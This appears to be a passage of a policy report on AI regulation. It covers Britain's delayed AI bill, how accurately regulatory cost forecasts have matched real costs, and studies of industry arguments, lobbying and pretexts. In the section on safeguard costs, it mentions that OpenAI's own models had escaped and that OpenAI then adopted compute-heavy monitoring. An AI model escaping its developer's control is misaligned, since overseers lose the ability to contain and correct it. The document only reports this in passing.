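The official record also shows that Burnham knew waiting could be dangerous. The AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, had written to him on November 29, and at the hearing he read aloud part of the letter, in which the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Its warning is still a reason not to wait a year for a summit, and Burnham partly accepted this when he acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then.

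Disagreement inside the government may have contributed to the delay. In October, Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A prime minister has an incentive to put international talks first when colleagues can't agree on a bill. Industry opposition is a less likely explanation, at least for rules on the most advanced models. Burnham told the committee that people in the leading laboratories had said "intervention is needed", according to a transcript posted by his questioner, Byrne (2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

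Records of the new Cabinet committee on AI could show whether ministers have drafted a bill and are holding it until there is an agreement, or have not settled what it should say. Britain normally keeps such papers closed for about twenty years. Outsiders will get earlier evidence from what the government does with the October clause, and from whether it introduces a bill if the G20 fails to agree.

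## Predicted costs of regulation checked against what happened

Newsom's veto of SB 1047, Youngkin's veto of HB 2094 and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order all relied partly on predictions of what the measure would cost industry. Nobody can check such a prediction once the measure is blocked or revoked. But many safety rules in other fields took effect despite similar warnings, and researchers have compared the forecasts with later estimates of the actual cost. Most of this work concerns pollution and workplace hazards in the United States.

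### Regulators' forecasts

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared government agencies' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates, usually by independent researchers, of what companies spent. The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3. An earlier working paper with the same authors and title (1999) covers 25 rules and classifies each one. It counts a forecast as about right if the later estimate fell within the agency's stated range or within 25 percent of its figure.

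| Forecast of | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

(The working paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but in its table six is the figure for cost per unit.)

Some rules cost less than predicted because companies complied with them less than regulators expected. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, greatly overestimated what steelmakers would spend to protect workers from coke oven fumes, mainly because many steelmakers didn't fully comply. In 4 of the 12 cases where the estimate of total cost was too high, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had planned for. Estimates of cost per unit avoid this problem. Those made by OSHA and the Environmental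 Protection Agency (EPA) were too high for six rules, too low for six and about right for seven.

Innovation explains many of the real savings. For example, scrubbers on power plant chimneys typically removed about 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide, while regulators had expected 80 to 85 percent. Harrington and colleagues also found causes of overestimation in the way agencies work. Agencies often soften a rule after estimating its cost and don't always update the estimate. They sometimes estimate the highest plausible cost on purpose, because a low figure could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court. Companies also complain loudly when a forecast is too low but have no reason to correct one that is too high.

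The sample probably exaggerates agencies' tendency to overestimate costs. Eight of the 25 rules used tradable permits, fees or similar incentives, which are rare in practice but popular with the economists who do these studies, and agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight. The EPA partly funded the research, and Morgenstern was on leave from a post there. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018), a later project with 34 comparisons across 24 rules, found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits.

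### Why a high average ratio doesn't prove bias

Simpson (2014) argues in *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* that the usual statistics don't establish that regulators' cost forecasts are biased upward. Those statistics therefore don't justify lowering every forecast.

Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of 100 for a rule whose true cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The forecast is unbiased, because the true cost averages 100. But a researcher who divides the forecast by the true cost will get 2 half the time and 0.67 the other half. These average 1.33, so the researcher might report that the agency exaggerates costs by a third. Dividing the true cost by the forecast instead gives 0.5 or 1.5, which average 1.

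Counting the overestimates can also mislead. If a rule has a three-in-four chance of costing 60 and a one-in-four chance of costing 220, a forecast of 100 is right on average but too high three times out of four. Simpson thinks the costs of regulation may often be skewed like this, because companies usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally face very high unexpected costs.

An earlier working paper with the same title, Simpson (2011), tests cost forecasts for 18 rules from the United States, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands and cannot reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With so few rules, the test could easily miss a real bias, as Simpson acknowledges. The individual forecasts were poor, though, ranging from about a fifth of the later cost to eleven times that cost. A rule forecast to cost $50 million could end up costing $4.5 million or $240 million.

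### Industry's own forecasts

Simpson's objection concerns forecasts by regulators, but opponents of a rule often quote industry's figures, which seem to have a worse record. The consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found in a 1980 study for the EPA that industry had overestimated the capital costs of four out of five rules, while the EPA had overestimated the costs of three. Anderson and Sherwood (2002), in *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs*, compared forecasts for vehicle and fuel rules with the price changes that followed. Forecasts from all sources tended to be too high, and the EPA's were the closest to the actual changes.

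In 1997, Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges argued for stricter environmental rules in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. They looked for every case in which researchers had compared a forecast of a rule's cost with what the rule cost, and found twelve. All the forecasts were too high, and eleven were at least double the actual cost. In 1993, for example, carmakers predicted that limits on the coolants in air conditioners would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car. By 1997 the estimate was $40 to $400. An executive at Firestone had warned that a limit on vinyl chloride put the plastics industry on a "collision course with economic disaster", but the industry met the limit for about $20 million a year.

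Skewed costs can't easily explain results like these. If the twelve forecasts had been of equal size and eleven were at least double the actual cost, the twelfth rule would have had to cost at least 6.5 times its forecast for the group to be right on average. Instead, it also cost less than predicted. But the twelve cases are weaker evidence about industry than they appear, because consultants hired by OSHA produced four of the forecasts that Simpson attributes to industry: those for asbestos, coke ovens, cotton dust and vinyl chloride.

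The most famous example, the price of sulfur dioxide permits, overstates how far industry overestimated the cost of regulation. Before the government introduced the tradable permits, industry expected them to cost up to $1,500 a ton and the EPA expected $750. In 1997 they sold for about $100, a fifteenth of industry's highest forecast, partly because the supply of permits was larger than anyone had expected. Goodstein and Hodges put the real cost of compliance at between a quarter and an eighth of industry's forecast.

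Industry is sometimes right that a rule will cost more than the government predicts. *Motor Vehicle Regulations*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that carmakers' cost estimates are usually higher than regulators' and gives the third brake light as an example. Harrington and colleagues mention in a footnote that this light cost about twice what the government had forecast. The American car and truck dealers' association, NADA, also found that the EPA had underestimated the costs of truck emission rules for 2004 to 2010 by a factor of two to five. The dealers used this finding to argue against the next set of rules, so it deserves the same caution as the figures from Goodstein and Hodges.

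A company can also have reasons to understate a cost. The chemical company DuPont owned patents on substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so it may have welcomed a ban on those chemicals as a chance to gain customers. A large AI developer that calls a safety law affordable may be counting on smaller rivals finding it harder to afford.

### Forecasts for AI rules in Europe

The most prominent forecasts for the EU's AI Act all date from before its main duties applied. In 2021 the European Commission published a study by the think tank CEPS and two consulting firms that put compliance at 17 percent of AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, used the Commission's figures to make a much gloomier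 forecast. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* predicted that the law would also cut AI investment by almost 20 percent, and that a smaller firm with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

CEPS (2021) replied that Mueller had misreported its numbers. It had estimated that a quality management system, meaning a company's written procedures for checking its own work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Only providers of high-risk AI needed such a system, and only those without one would pay the full amount. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left this cost out of their own assessment because they thought most AI companies already had such systems.

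Both sides therefore used similar cost estimates but disagreed about how many companies would have to pay. Mueller agreed that the debate depended on what share of AI systems counted as high-risk. If compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of high-risk systems, and those systems receive a tenth of all AI investment, the average burden across all AI investment is 1.7 percent.

Mueller's figure for a single firm, €400,000, has held up better than the economy-wide total. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that it costs roughly $600,000 to bring a high-risk system into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. This is higher than Mueller's figure, and the office has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

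Nobody can yet have measured what it costs to comply with most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they now start in December 2027 or later. The trade group DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year, in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that calls on the EU to postpone the law. The group's members also report that their compliance costs have risen by 13 percent in six years, but that figure covers nearly 40 new technology regulations.

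### Forecasts for the largest models

Rules on frontier models apply to far fewer companies, which have far more money. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months on San Francisco salaries, would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second, and would require €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total came to about €820,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment, for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent, for one trained with 10^26, the threshold in SB 53.

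Rinehart (2025), an opponent of regulation, reached an estimate of a similar order of magnitude for New York. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart asked several chatbots to read the June version of the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so this would have been roughly half of one percent of the training cost for a developer with one such model. These figures exclude an outside auditor's fees and any fines, but a critic of the bill had little reason to choose a method that understated its cost.

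*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) used three chatbots to estimate the burden of a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed under Biden's AI order. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if it applied to 15 companies. Industry groups called this much too low. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours per company, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart took the chatbots' answers on this and two other rules as a sign that governments underestimate compliance costs, but ChatGPT's estimate for this rule was lower than the official figure. The chatbots also have no records of what compliance costs, so their answers are guesses.

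Even using Claude's figure, the paperwork would take the 15 companies about 17,000 hours a year, or $3.4 million at $200 an hour. If reporting test results was a serious barrier to innovation, as Trump said, the paperwork can't have been the reason.

The laws that passed are lighter than the bills people argued about. California legislators dropped an independent audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53. New York amended the RAISE Act after Rinehart's forecast and delayed its enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original forecasts will turn out to be higher than real spending, partly because legislators removed some of the costs.

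The laws may also add little to what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS covering the period up to June 2026, finds that the state AI laws that passed mirror industry practice. Complying with them therefore costs little, but they also prevent less harm than a law that changed what developers do. A supporter who leaves existing safety tests out of a law's cost can't count them as a benefit of the law.

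### Safeguards and delay cost more than paperwork

Most of these forecasts cover the cost of staff time, documents and evaluations, with much less on the cost of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's statement that it introduced its ASL-3 protections "at reasonable costs" is useful because it describes something the developer has already done. But the company had a reason to present the protections it kept as affordable and the commitments it dropped as unaffordable.

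OpenAI estimates more specifically that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that ratio held for a training run with €100 million of computing, the monitoring would cost about €20 million, many times The Future Society's figure for compliance. OpenAI adopted this monitoring after its own models had escaped, so the cost doesn't come from a law, but a law requiring such monitoring everywhere would impose it on any developer doing less.

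Delay can cost more than compliance. The Future Society puts the total investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations at about €2 billion. If that money could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, each month the finished model waits for approval costs about €17 million, or twelve times the forecast cost of compliance, before counting lost sales. A developer could therefore be right that a law is expensive even if every published estimate of the paperwork cost is small, but it would have to show that the law causes a delay and how long that delay lasts.

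Slower innovation across a whole industry is the hardest cost to measure. Harrington and colleagues left it out because nobody could attribute it to a particular rule. They cite economic models in which the long-run cost of regulation to society is 30 to 50 percent higher than what companies spend on compliance. In other studies they cite, estimates of what each dollar of reported spending really costs a company range from about 80 cents across eleven industries to as much as $12 in steel. The cost can be less than a dollar because new equipment can make a factory more productive as well as cleaner.

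Comparing developers that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't can mislead when the companies compete with each other, as Morgenstern explains. Suppose SB 53 slowed a large developer and its customers moved to a smaller one just under the $500 million threshold. The smaller company would grow because of the law, and the gap between the two would exaggerate how much innovation California had lost. There are also so few frontier developers that one successful product could outweigh any effect of the law.

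### How much to discount a claim about cost

A government agency's forecast of direct costs is a reasonable central estimate with a very wide margin of error. Halving an itemized forecast from a rule's opponents is a sensible first step, because the environmental forecasts were so often at least double the real cost. Halving is only a rule of thumb, but it shows whether the dispute over cost could change the verdict. For the power-grid rule, it lowers the cut in yearly risk needed to break even from 0.05 to 0.025 percentage points. Only someone who expects a cut between those two figures would change their verdict, and that person has reason to check how the opponents estimated the cost.

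Cost forecasts for rejected measures may deserve a larger discount than those for measures that passed. Imagine two rules that would each cost $100 million. By chance, analysts forecast $70 million for one and $130 million for the other, and a governor vetoes anything forecast to cost more than $110 million. The governor vetoes only the rule whose cost the analysts overestimated. Retrospective studies can't detect this because, as Simpson points out, nobody can observe the cost of a rule that never took effect.

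The record on pollution could still be a poor guide to AI. American pollution laws often required regulators to identify a working technology before they set a standard. Companies were free to find something cheaper, so the forecast cost was close to a maximum. No working technology exists for some AI safeguards, such as RAND's highest level of security, so forecasts of their cost could be far too low. The closest parallel among environmental rules is the requirement to blend renewable fuels into gasoline and diesel, which relied on advanced biofuels that developed more slowly than expected. Morgenstern reports that the cost, as measured by the price of fuel credits, exceeded the EPA's forecast by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013.

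Rules that require only reports, published plans and outside tests don't have this problem, because developers already know how to do all three. They also leave less room for the kind of invention that made scrubbers cheaper, although developers could use their own models to do some of the work. The larger uncertainty is how many companies will have to comply. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will pass a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, so a forecast based on today's handful will underestimate the total cost even if the cost per company is right.

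Lawmakers can address some of this uncertainty in the rule itself. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that regulations often contain escape hatches in case compliance proves much more expensive than expected. An AI law could, for example, suspend an audit requirement for any developer whose audit costs exceeded a set share of its training budget. A developer that sincerely fears open-ended costs should find such a law much easier to accept.

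## Studies of many statements: recurring arguments and the interests behind them

Opponents of proposed AI rules repeatedly argue that a rule will cost too much, slow innovation or help foreign rivals, or that it can't work. Several groups of researchers have collected many such statements to find out who makes them and what evidence they offer.

### How researchers count arguments

The usual method is content analysis. Researchers choose a set of texts and write a codebook that defines the categories they are looking for. Coders then label each passage that fits a category. At least two coders should label the same texts independently, because if they often disagree, the results depend on who did the labeling.

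Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules or rule-makers to its own advantage. They coded the articles for 27 tactics, such as lobbying and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, and found 249 instances. The most common argument accompanying these tactics, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

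The choice of articles made a large difference. The team took 25 from articles it had already collected because they were about capture, and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits.

| Tactic or argument | Share of the 25 collected articles | Share of the 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
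| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |

Neither column shows how much lobbying took place, since reporters can only write about the lobbying they discover.

Two people coded each article. They chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles, agreed on at least one tactic for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. With 27 tactics to choose from, even careful coders would rarely match perfectly, and some of the mismatches were oversights. Still, another pair might have chosen different labels.

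Coders also sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 statements as complaints about cost. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, they would have matched on 68 statements on average. If they actually match on 84, which is halfway between 68 and 100, kappa is 0.5.

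Even with good agreement, the argument counts wouldn't measure honesty. Birhane and colleagues treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a narrative that rationalizes capture, and have no separate category for regulations that really would stifle innovation. Their count shows how often the argument appears in the news, but not how often it is wrong.

### Hirschman's three arguments

The economist Albert Hirschman classified similar objections to earlier political and social reforms in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He examined two centuries of opposition and found three standard arguments: perversity (the reform will backfire), futility (it will achieve nothing), and jeopardy (it will endanger something people already value).

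*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to make a perversity argument. In the model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and a second company adapts it to a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the second company can make the technology less safe, perhaps because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the second. A suitable standard for both companies improves safety and performance. The argument therefore supports wider regulation over rules that cover only the uses of AI, which Newsom seemed to prefer when he vetoed SB 1047.

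Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes a futility argument from William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can get the algorithms. This is a good argument against banning algorithms that are already public, but a much weaker one against a rule for the next frontier model, which only a few companies can afford to train. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes a narrower futility argument, that a model's score on standardized tests doesn't show how it will behave after release, though regulators hope these tests will work like crash tests for cars. If the argument is right, a law that relied on test scores would achieve little, but a law requiring incident reports could still work.

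Dally also made a jeopardy argument when he urged senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries which drop their safeguards to win a race end up sharing the danger. This is the collective action problem between countries, so the reply supports an international agreement more clearly than it supports restraint by a single country.

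An argument can fit one of Hirschman's patterns and still be right. In the cost-benefit test, perversity means that Δp is negative, futility means that it is close to zero, and jeopardy means that C includes the loss of something valuable. Most objections, good or bad, have to take one of these forms. Hirschman also found stock arguments among reformers, such as the claim that only immediate action can prevent a disaster, which is sometimes true.

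The categories are more useful for spotting objections that conflict. An opponent can't consistently say both that a rule will have no effect and that it will do great damage. Leach sees a similar contradiction in the Senate testimony, where industry witnesses described AI as inevitable but also as easily stalled by regulation. The witnesses could answer that AI will advance somewhere in the world whatever Congress does, while America's lead is easy to lose.

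### Who says what to legislators and regulators

Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages of about three lines by theme and found three themes that industry witnesses raised and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values.

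Her most interesting evidence is that witnesses' caveats were later dropped. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in AI development because he didn't think it was "going to happen".

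Leach coded the testimony by herself, reports no check on whether another coder would agree, and illustrates each theme with chosen quotations instead of counting how often it came up. She set out to look for framings that favored industry. Her witness counts are inconsistent, since she says 21 people testified but later describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen. The study is good evidence that senators heard and repeated these arguments, but it doesn't show how common rival arguments were or whether the testimony changed any senator's mind.

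*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines how organizations respond when people challenge an AI system. The study covers 43 disputes, selected from an initial 87 because in each one someone had made a specific demand of an identifiable organization. The organizations responded in six ways: they denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted who could complain, defended the system as the right choice, kept evidence secret, or made small concessions and delayed.

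Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer, was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. People whose budgets were cut argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order requiring Idaho to replace the formula. Fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho had still not fully complied.

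Some responses of these kinds are true. In Detroit, a false facial recognition match led to an accusation against a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the software. Pi and colleagues classify this as a defense of the system but accept that such explanations are sometimes valid.

One researcher coded all 43 disputes, and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 of the disputes, mainly because the checkers found documents that the first coder had missed. Anyone judging a single dispute could also miss documents by stopping the search too early. The sample also overrepresents disputes that reached the courts or the news, so it can show which responses exist but not how common they are.

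The outcomes provide some evidence about the motives of the organizations as a group. Four disputes ended within a year, including one over an algorithm that graded British school leavers. In all four, the harm was plain and the organization had a cheap alternative. Disputes that threatened a large contract or a major investment were much harder to win, even with organized public support. Organizations seem to give the cost of a concession at least as much weight as the merits of the complaint. But the merits were also easier to dispute in the expensive cases, where the harm often lay in the future.

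### Do businesses overwhelm regulators with evidence?

Federal agencies in the United States invite written comments before they make rules, and critics worry that companies use their technical knowledge to dominate this process. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that concern on 2,664 comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. An AI model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its work against comments they had labeled by hand. The model found about 90 percent of the sentences containing citations, and about 82 percent of the sentences it picked out did contain one. Four people had first tested the categories on six comments, and their agreement on where the citations were had a kappa of 0.71.

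In comments of equal length, businesses gave fewer citations than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

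These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with references, but a citation count is a crude measure of evidence. A company can describe its own test data without citing anything, and the researchers left out reports that commenters attached as supplements. They also didn't examine the purpose of each citation or whether it influenced the agency.

Tran and colleagues also say that citing so few sources conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they describe those calls as a potential delaying tactic. The averages can't establish this conflict because the 709 business comments came from many kinds of company, and the study doesn't show that the companies demanding more evidence were the ones citing few sources. Testing this would require comparing each company's demands for evidence with the sources cited in its own comments.

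### How objections narrowed a disclosure bill

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what such arguments achieve, because it follows the objections to one bill through the legislature. The bill, California's Assembly Bill 2013, makes developers publish information about the data they use to train AI. Early amendments widened it. Opponents then complained that the bill was technically difficult, that its terms were vague, and that it would expose trade secrets.

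Legislators responded by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and later let developers give a general range for the number of data points. They also added exemptions, such as one for systems that operate aircraft. After opponents objected to the broad definition of AI, legislators limited the bill to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

Some of these changes answered the objections well. A summary reveals fewer secrets than a full description, and "generative AI" is a clearer category than "artificial intelligence". But legislators also made the required disclosures less specific, when they could have met the complaint about vagueness by listing exactly what developers had to disclose.

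When the law took effect in 2026, OpenAI and Google published short, general statements about their data. Anthropic's was more detailed, but Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it still forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. The amendments therefore didn't satisfy everyone, but the trade secret argument wasn't necessarily a pretext, because even a summary might reveal something useful to a competitor.

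The legislative record shows that the wording became narrower after the objections, but not how much of the narrowing came from good arguments and how much from pressure. Legislators had reason to respond to both.

### Safety as a reason for less oversight

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies can use safety work to argue against binding rules. Developers present tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support their own voluntary frameworks. When legislators propose requiring safeguards, some of the same developers reply that the science of testing is "nascent". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told California in 2024 that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

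The two positions are compatible if a company can correct its own framework quickly while a statute stays fixed for years. Together they support a law that regulators can update, or one that requires testing without specifying the tests, but not leaving everything to the companies. Amodei's premise also looks sincere, because Anthropic later had the same problem with its own policy when its tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous.

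Another example concerns techniques for training AI without gathering everyone's data in one place, which companies promote as protection for privacy. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that using such techniques would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets, or to give regulators direct access to the data. Both claims can be true, because a developer that doesn't hold the data can't easily check it or share it with regulators.

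Yew and Judge selected their examples to illustrate a theory, so the examples don't show how often companies do this. They don't argue that the safety techniques fail, and they note that whether an argument is a pretext can depend on the speaker's intentions.

### Lobbyists and funded experts

Evidence about money is easier to find than evidence about intentions. Yew and Judge report that the number of companies lobbying on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* counted about thirty lobbyists at Meta and reported that IBM had around ten working full-time on AI. Such figures show how much a company has at stake, but they are weak evidence of whether it is honest, because a company that sincerely thinks a rule is useless and expensive has as much reason to hire lobbyists as one that fears the rule would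 work.

Companies also pay for research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped finance a fund for AI safety research, and Meta has given grants to university researchers who design tests for AI models. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. Ten mentioned influence over academics and 15 mentioned influence over which issues reach the agenda, though these are informed impressions rather than measurements.

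Funding can distort a debate even if it never changes an expert's opinion. In a hypothetical group of 100 economists, 30 already think a safety rule would cost too much, and a company funds 20 of those 30. All the funded economists then oppose the rule, compared with 10 of the other 80, or 12.5 percent. The funding gives the 20 more time and publicity, so legislators may hear far more from the 30 opponents than from the other 70 economists. Researchers would need to know each economist's earlier views to tell whether the company changed opinions or funded people who already agreed with it.

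### Comparing public and private positions

A private letter can be better evidence than a budget, because it may show a company telling officials something different from what it tells the public. By June 2023, Altman had told the Senate subcommittee that AI could "cause significant harm to the world", and he was visiting capitals around the world to call for regulation. That month, Time magazine reported on a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. Time had obtained it through freedom of information requests. In the paper, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself.

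OpenAI was therefore seeking lighter treatment for its existing products some months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, won praise for inviting regulation. But Altman's warnings were mostly about more powerful future systems, and GPT-3 dated from 2020. Someone could sincerely want strict rules for future systems and light ones for GPT-3. The paper is a good reason to ask which rules a company means when it says it supports regulation, but it is only weak evidence that either position was a pretext.

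AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* draws a similar contrast, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US government in August 2024 while much of the industry was fighting SB 1047. OpenAI itself both signed an agreement and opposed the bill, but a developer can consistently agree to tests and object to legal duties.

A contradiction would be much clearer if the statements concerned the same rule, period and factual claim. For example, if a company told legislators that it couldn't meet an audit requirement and told investors in the same month that it already did, one of the statements would have to be false.

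### From interest to pretext

A party with a financial stake may be right, and it often knows the most. A frontier developer knows better than any regulator what its safeguards cost and how its models fail. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Officials would lose much of that information if they ignored all such parties. They would do better to ask for the underlying data, especially when nobody else can check a claim.

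Supporters of regulation have interests too. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* criticizes a "well-financed lobbying effort" in the name of safety and points to a network of policy advisers backed by a billionaire. Industry usually faces the same criticism, which is an equally weak reply to an argument in both cases. A warning about biological weapons may be true even if donors funded it, as may an objection about liability raised by Meta's lobbyists.

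Industry does not always want fewer rules, either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that hastily written AI regulation will tend over time to reflect large companies' preferences, because they have more resources than the public and more reason to follow the details. A governor could sincerely give this reason for vetoing a bill that the largest developers support, and a small developer that would struggle to comply could make the same argument out of self-interest.

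Studies of groups can still help readers decide how suspicious to be at the start. Suppose researchers had established that 60 percent of industry objections of a certain kind were pretexts. A reader would start by giving a new objection of that kind a 60 percent chance of being a pretext. Suppose legislators then fixed the problem the company had named, and the company dropped its opposition. If a sincere company were four times as likely to do this as one using a pretext, the chance of a pretext would fall to about 27 percent, so one piece of evidence about the case would outweigh the group average.

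None of these studies provides a figure like that 60 percent. They count how often people use an argument, cite a source or deny responsibility. Calculating how often stated reasons are pretexts would require knowing the motives in many individual cases. Researchers could get closer by extending what Shen and colleagues did with AB 2013 to many bills. They would record each opponent's stated objection, check whether an amendment fully resolved it, and count how many opponents then dropped their opposition.
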